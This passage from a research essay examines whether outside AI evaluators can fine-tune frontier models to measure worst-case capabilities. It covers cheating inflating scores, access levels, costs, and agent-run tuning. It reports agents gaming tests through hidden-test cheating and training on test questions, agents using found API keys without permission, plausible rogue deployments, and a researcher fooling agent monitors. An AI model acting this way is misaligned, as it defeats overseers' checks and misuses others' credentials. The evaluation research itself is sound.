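METR considered none of these figures robust. It judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this judgment mainly on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but it warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

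### Why cheating makes a training gain hard to see

The highest estimate for Sol is about 24 times the lowest. Scoring had mattered much less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months earlier. METR found 14 real cases of cheating in 385 runs of that model, and counting them as successes would have raised its time horizon by a factor of 1.4, from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes.

Suppose an evaluator fine-tuned Sol and doubled the length of tasks it could complete. That would be a valuable finding, but one doubling is small compared with the uncertainty in the table. It would help to compare the two versions directly, running both on the same tasks and scoring them by the same rule. METR notes that errors in its estimates for different models are highly correlated, since much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite. The difference between two versions can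 therefore be more certain than either estimate alone.

Fine-tuning can spoil this comparison by changing how often the model cheats. Reinforcement learning rewards an agent for passing a check, and an agent that finds the hidden tests will pass it. In an invented example, a model attempts 20 long tasks before and after fine-tuning. The number it solves honestly rises from 8 to 9, while the number it passes by cheating rises from 4 to 7.

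| Treatment of cheating | Before training | After training | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 40% | 45% | 5 points |
| Discard the attempts | 50% | 69% | 19 points |
| Count it as success | 60% | 80% | 20 points |

The model has learned to solve one more task, or perhaps a few more if we count those it cheated on but could have solved honestly. An evaluator can reduce this uncertainty by blocking the ways the agent cheated and rerunning the tasks, as Liu and colleagues did for leaked solutions. That takes time, and the agent may find other ways to cheat. The problem also extends beyond METR's tasks. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its own hacking evaluations.

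Changes to the task suite can also be mistaken for gains in ability. When METR (2026) moved to a new version of the suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the model had not changed. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11%, and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. An evaluator who tests the fine-tuned model on new tasks has to test the original on them as well.

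### AISI's protocol

AISI has been more explicit about wanting to fine-tune. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) lists fine-tuning among the methods AISI used, along with prompts, sampling settings, scaffolds and ways around safeguards. It says evaluators need a version of the model trained only to be helpful, the ability to switch safeguards off, and access to a fine-tuning API. Its example of fine-tuning is training on questions and answers in the subject of the test, which is much easier than training an agent on long trajectories. AISI also admitted that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to measure anything close to what a well-motivated actor could achieve.

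AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, summarises a protocol that AISI researchers had spent two months standardising. It tells researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test material out of the data used for elicitation, and report both successful and failed methods. It also tells them to exhaust the prompting techniques that might help and to fix egregious failures in the agent, which resembles METR's treatment of spurious failures.

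The summary lists five kinds of elicitation:

- prompts that encourage the model to plan or split up a task
- tools such as a command line or internet access
- generating several answers and choosing the best
- agent scaffolds
- groups of model instances that criticise or debate one another

AISI's list does not include fine-tuning, but the list is only a set of examples, and AISI's advice to handle differences between training and test data properly would make most sense for researchers who sometimes train models. The omission is therefore weak evidence that the institute had stopped fine-tuning, and better evidence that it did not expect its researchers to try fine-tuning first.

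AISI also wants its experiments to reflect attackers with different levels of elicitation skill, subject knowledge and computing power. Meeting that goal would sometimes require fine-tuning, since a well-equipped attacker who had stolen a model would consider it.

AISI's reported practice gives a similar impression. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) describes a study in which nine models each attempted 71 hacking challenges ten times. The agents used ReAct, a simple scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The institute's researchers then analysed the 6,390 transcripts to check whether bugs or poor elicitation had held the agents back. This kind of analysis can show that an agent gave up too early, but not how much training it to persist would raise its score.

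Lack of skill is probably not the main obstacle, since AISI's own researchers fine-tuned models in the sandbagging game with Cedar and Oak. In October 2026, AISI also reported that filtering dangerous data out of the training of open protein models was an effective safeguard, but might not survive fine-tuning. Most likely, AISI sometimes fine-tunes models but does not routinely train leading closed models as agents before testing them.

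An evaluator with a fixed computing budget can spend it on training or on longer test attempts, and the longer attempts need no special access. AISI found that letting an agent use more computation during a test changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how quickly the leading models seem to improve.

### Other government institutes

Government institutes have no common rule about fine-tuning. In July 2026 their international network for AI measurement (NAAIMES) published a document on best practice for evaluations. For issues specific to agents, such as scaffold design, NAAIMES (2026) refers readers to other publications, including one from the US standards agency NIST and METR's example protocol. METR's protocol accompanies guidelines that call for basic fine-tuning, so an institute that follows the reference will come across that advice, but this is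 much weaker than requiring institutes to fine-tune.

The US institute, CAISI, has tested closed models before release. In late 2024, under its earlier name, it and AISI jointly evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It is unclear whether CAISI fine-tunes closed models. It didn't fine-tune the open-weight GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own servers, so limited access can't fully explain what institutes leave out.

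### Reviewing the developer's training

An evaluator that can't train a model can still check how the developer trained it. METR did this in 2025 for OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI gave METR a draft of its paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini, an earlier model that OpenAI had fine-tuned by the same method. METR met OpenAI's researchers to clear up questions and then made 17 recommendations.

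METR's review covered only biology and hacking, and METR had no part in OpenAI's decision to leave out AI self-improvement. OpenAI would consider a recommendation only if it concerned better elicitation or additional tests, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. METR also signed a nondisclosure agreement and, at OpenAI's request, removed one reference to an unpublished draft from its public summary.

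| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's recommendations. METR reports that number but also gives figures that add up to eight, and doesn't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that OpenAI counted METR's request for clear criteria for rating a model "High" as adopted, while METR considered it only partly addressed.

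The review improved the experiment. METR recommended training data that more closely resembled an important test of laboratory protocols, and OpenAI added protocols with deliberate errors for the model to find. METR also asked for further checks on that test. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models.

METR had less success finding out where the threshold was. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not tell METR what they were or how it had chosen them. A reviewer who doesn't know the threshold can judge whether the developer trained the model well, but can't tell how close the trained model came to it.

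Reviewing is far cheaper than repeating the training, and it lets an outside organisation influence an experiment it couldn't afford to run. But a reviewer can't tell what a better recipe would have achieved. The FrogNano and Arctic-SWE projects got very different gains from the same small Qwen model, though both recipes might have seemed sensible to a reviewer. The limit of 14 business days also discouraged larger changes. If the hacking agents needed training on a wide range of long tasks, as their poor time management suggests, somebody would have had to build those tasks first.

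METR has since done more of this kind of work. Its *Featured Research* lists reviews of three Anthropic risk assessments between October 2025 and May 2026, including one about automated research. Reviewers can examine evidence that no outside test would produce, such as how much the developer's own staff rely on the model. But they can examine fine-tuning results only if the developer has done some fine-tuning.

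### Access to fine-tuning

Charnock and colleagues sort access to a model into levels and suggest which standards in the EU's Code of Practice each level meets.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | Standard in the Code | When it may be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send text and read the output, sometimes including the reasoning | "Best practice" | Minor updates or low-risk models |
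| Grey-box | Also see some internals, such as the probability of each word | "The state of the art" | Significant jumps in capability |
| White-box | Also see all internals and fine-tune the model | "More innovative" | Very large jumps, or when release depends on the result |

Under this scheme, METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was black-box, though generous. Only the highest level includes fine-tuning, so a developer could meet the two lower standards without allowing it. The match with the Code is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation, and they expect the standards to change.

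Putting all fine-tuning at the highest level seems too strict. An evaluator could use the kind of fine-tuning service that companies have sold to ordinary customers, with the training-data filters switched off. Charnock and colleagues themselves favour such arrangements, in which the evaluator works on the model through an interface that gives no access to the weights.

A fine-tuning service limits how well evaluators can test the worst case. The one METR used for its GPT-4 experiment offered only supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning for an agent needs a closer connection between the evaluator's and developer's systems, because the model has to act in the evaluator's environment thousands of times while the developer's machines update its weights.

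The developer can also see whatever passes through its service. AISI wants guarantees that companies won't log its tests, so that it can share enough to build trust in the results without revealing its whole method. Training data would reveal more than prompts do, because it contains the evaluator's tasks and successful solutions to them. A company that kept the data could later train its models on it, deliberately or by accident, and spoil the test.

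Handing over the weights would solve these problems but create a worse one, because the evaluator would have to guard one of the most valuable files in the industry as well as the developer does. Even without the weights, an evaluator who can fine-tune may learn how to bring out harmful abilities or get past safeguards, and Charnock and colleagues accept that this knowledge could help attackers if it leaked. They think developers can manage the risk with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, audit trails and secure rooms on site. They are more cautious about newer technical tools that let someone work with the weights without seeing them, and these tools are still inefficient for large computations.

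### Time, data and staff

Even if evaluators had access to fine-tuning, they would often have too little time to do it before a release. AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR received an early version on 4 November 2025 and what became the final version on 7 November. On 12 November, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. If METR had spent the first week fine-tuning the early version, it would have had to decide whether the result still applied to the final version.

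AISI divides its tests into tiers by how long they take. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Tests with elicitation designed for the model take one to two weeks, and the most intensive can take several weeks. The institute designs and reviews its evaluations in advance so that it can start as soon as it gets the model. An evaluator could prepare training data and environments in the same way, but would still have to adjust the training to the new model. Liu and colleagues found that unsuitable settings can make training unstable.

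AISI has also considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, earlier versions that resemble the one due for release. This might give an evaluator enough time to fine-tune the proxy, measure the gain, and add it to the final model's score as a safety margin. OpenAI developed its malicious fine-tuning in a similar way, getting preliminary results on o4-mini before it trained gpt-oss. The weak point is the assumption that both models would gain equally, and AISI regards the definition of "sufficiently similar" as an open question.

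Good training data for these dangerous abilities is scarce. An evaluator can download thousands of programming tasks with automatic checks, but there is no comparable public collection of tasks in which an agent keeps itself running for a week. METR has very few tasks longer than 20 hours even for testing, and if it trained on those, it would have none left to measure the result.

Evaluators also need staff who know how to train agents, and the companies they are checking compete for the same people. METR has some of this expertise. According to METR's *Notes*, its researchers fine-tuned four reasoning models in early 2026 to see how well the models could learn to control what they write in their reasoning. Training on small datasets raised the average success rate on unfamiliar tasks from 2.9% to 8.8%. An independent evaluator can easily run an experiment of this size, but training an agent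 for long tasks takes much more engineering.

### What a training run costs

Renting the computers is often the cheaper part. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, give a price of $2.50 to $3 an hour for one Nvidia H100 GPU. The cost of a run is then

number of GPUs × hours × price per hour.

The smallest run below is the size that Rank and colleagues used. The middle run uses the same number of GPUs as Liu and colleagues' training runs and is assumed to last one week. The largest is a hypothetical run for a very large open-weight model.

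| Run | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU for 10 hours | 10 | $25–30 |
| 8 GPUs for one week | 1,344 | $3,360–4,032 |
| 256 GPUs for two weeks | 86,016 | $215,000–258,000 |

Three attempts at the middle run, to allow for poor settings and luck, would cost about $10,000 to $12,000. Two engineers preparing it for two months, at an assumed $20,000 a month each, would cost another $80,000. The total would be less than 5% of the $2 million that METR allowed for an evaluation in 2024.

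That sum is enough to train a small model, which is useful for estimating margins, but small models aren't the ones people are worried about. A single attempt at the largest run, using one recipe, would take more than a tenth of METR's limit. OpenAI's simulated attacker had a budget of at least $1 million. Evaluators can't train a closed model themselves on rented GPUs, whatever their budget, because they don't have the weights.

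The evaluator also has to test the model before and after training. METR's limit of 32 million tokens per attempt would allow up to 3.1 billion tokens for one attempt at each of the 97 longer tasks it used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR needs several attempts at each task. Most attempts use less than the limit, and developers give METR tokens for its tests. But METR accepts no payment for the evaluations, so it would have to pay for the training compute from its other funds unless a developer donated that too.

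### Whether AI agents could do the tuning

If AI agents could fine-tune models well, evaluators would need fewer specialists. PostTrainBench, which Yu and colleagues used in their experiments with workflows and tools, tests a similar ability. The agent has ten hours on one GPU, with internet access, and must choose a training method and find or make the data itself. Rank and colleagues used four base models of up to 4 billion parameters each, and seven tests ranging from school mathematics to health advice.

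In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, produced models that averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the raw models and 51.1% for the official versions trained by the models' developers. The raw models reached 18.1% without training when the prompt included a few worked examples. So adding examples to the prompt achieved more than two thirds of the agent's apparent gain, and no agent consistently beat that prompt.

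Agents did better on narrow targets. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of function calling, in which the model has to write a correct request to a tool. The official version scored 67%. Function calling is one component of agency, and evaluators might already be able to use an agent to train a model to format its tool requests correctly. But each test item is a single request, which is much simpler than a day of autonomous work.

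The results also varied a lot. GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5% on function calling, with a standard deviation of 40.8 points. An evaluator would therefore have to run several agents and keep the best model, which is affordable at these prices. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 worked for 9 hours 20 minutes on a coding test. Its first training run timed out after almost six hours, so it cut the data to a tenth and tried again. It raised the model's score from 0% to 37.3% for $4.62 in API charges and at most $30 for the GPU.

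Rank and colleagues caught some agents training on the test questions or submitting an official model they had downloaded. Other agents found API keys and used them without permission to generate training data. An evaluator who delegates training to an agent needs to check its work closely, because a contaminated model would make the elicitation gap look large. The danger is greater if the agent is training another model to replicate itself or break into networks, since an agent willing to use somebody else's keys might not keep that training inside the laboratory.

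These results probably understate what current agents can do. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had scored 9.9%, so the best score more than doubled within two model generations. Yu and colleagues' workflows later raised GPT-5.4's score to 26.9%. The leading models of autumn 2026 are considerably stronger, but there are no known published scores for them on this benchmark.

Success on the benchmark wouldn't show that an agent can do agentic fine-tuning, because the models are small, the answers are short, and ten hours on one GPU is too little for much reinforcement learning on long tasks. If agents do learn to do agentic fine-tuning, attackers will benefit too. A small group of thieves with $100,000 might then get results that now require a team of specialists, and evaluators would have to assume a larger gap(B) for the same budget.

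### Evaluators inside the companies

METR has begun to work around the access problem by examining companies from the inside. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the companies shared non-public information about how they used those models. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission. But it thought the agents could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

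This approach reduces the need for fine-tuning when the danger is what a company's own agents might do, because METR can test the strongest version the staff use. METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for risks from misalignment than testing one model at its public release. These assessments are less informative about theft, because a thief could train the stolen model for purposes the company never had.

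In the same period, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes. METR could hardly have learned this through an API. However, the work did not involve training a model.

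Such arrangements may become more common. In September 2026, according to the news agency ANI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. It isn't clear whether either pledge includes permission to fine-tune, so embedded evaluators may still be able only to run models and read documents.

Fine-tuning would be easiest to arrange inside the company that developed the model. The evaluator could choose the tasks and the training budget, have the company's engineers run the training on the company's machines, and read the transcripts afterwards. The weights would stay with the company, and the evaluator would not have to hire a training team. It would have to trust the engineers to train the model as well as they could, so it would need to see their training records and compare the gain from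 fine-tuning with what the same team achieves on its commercial models.
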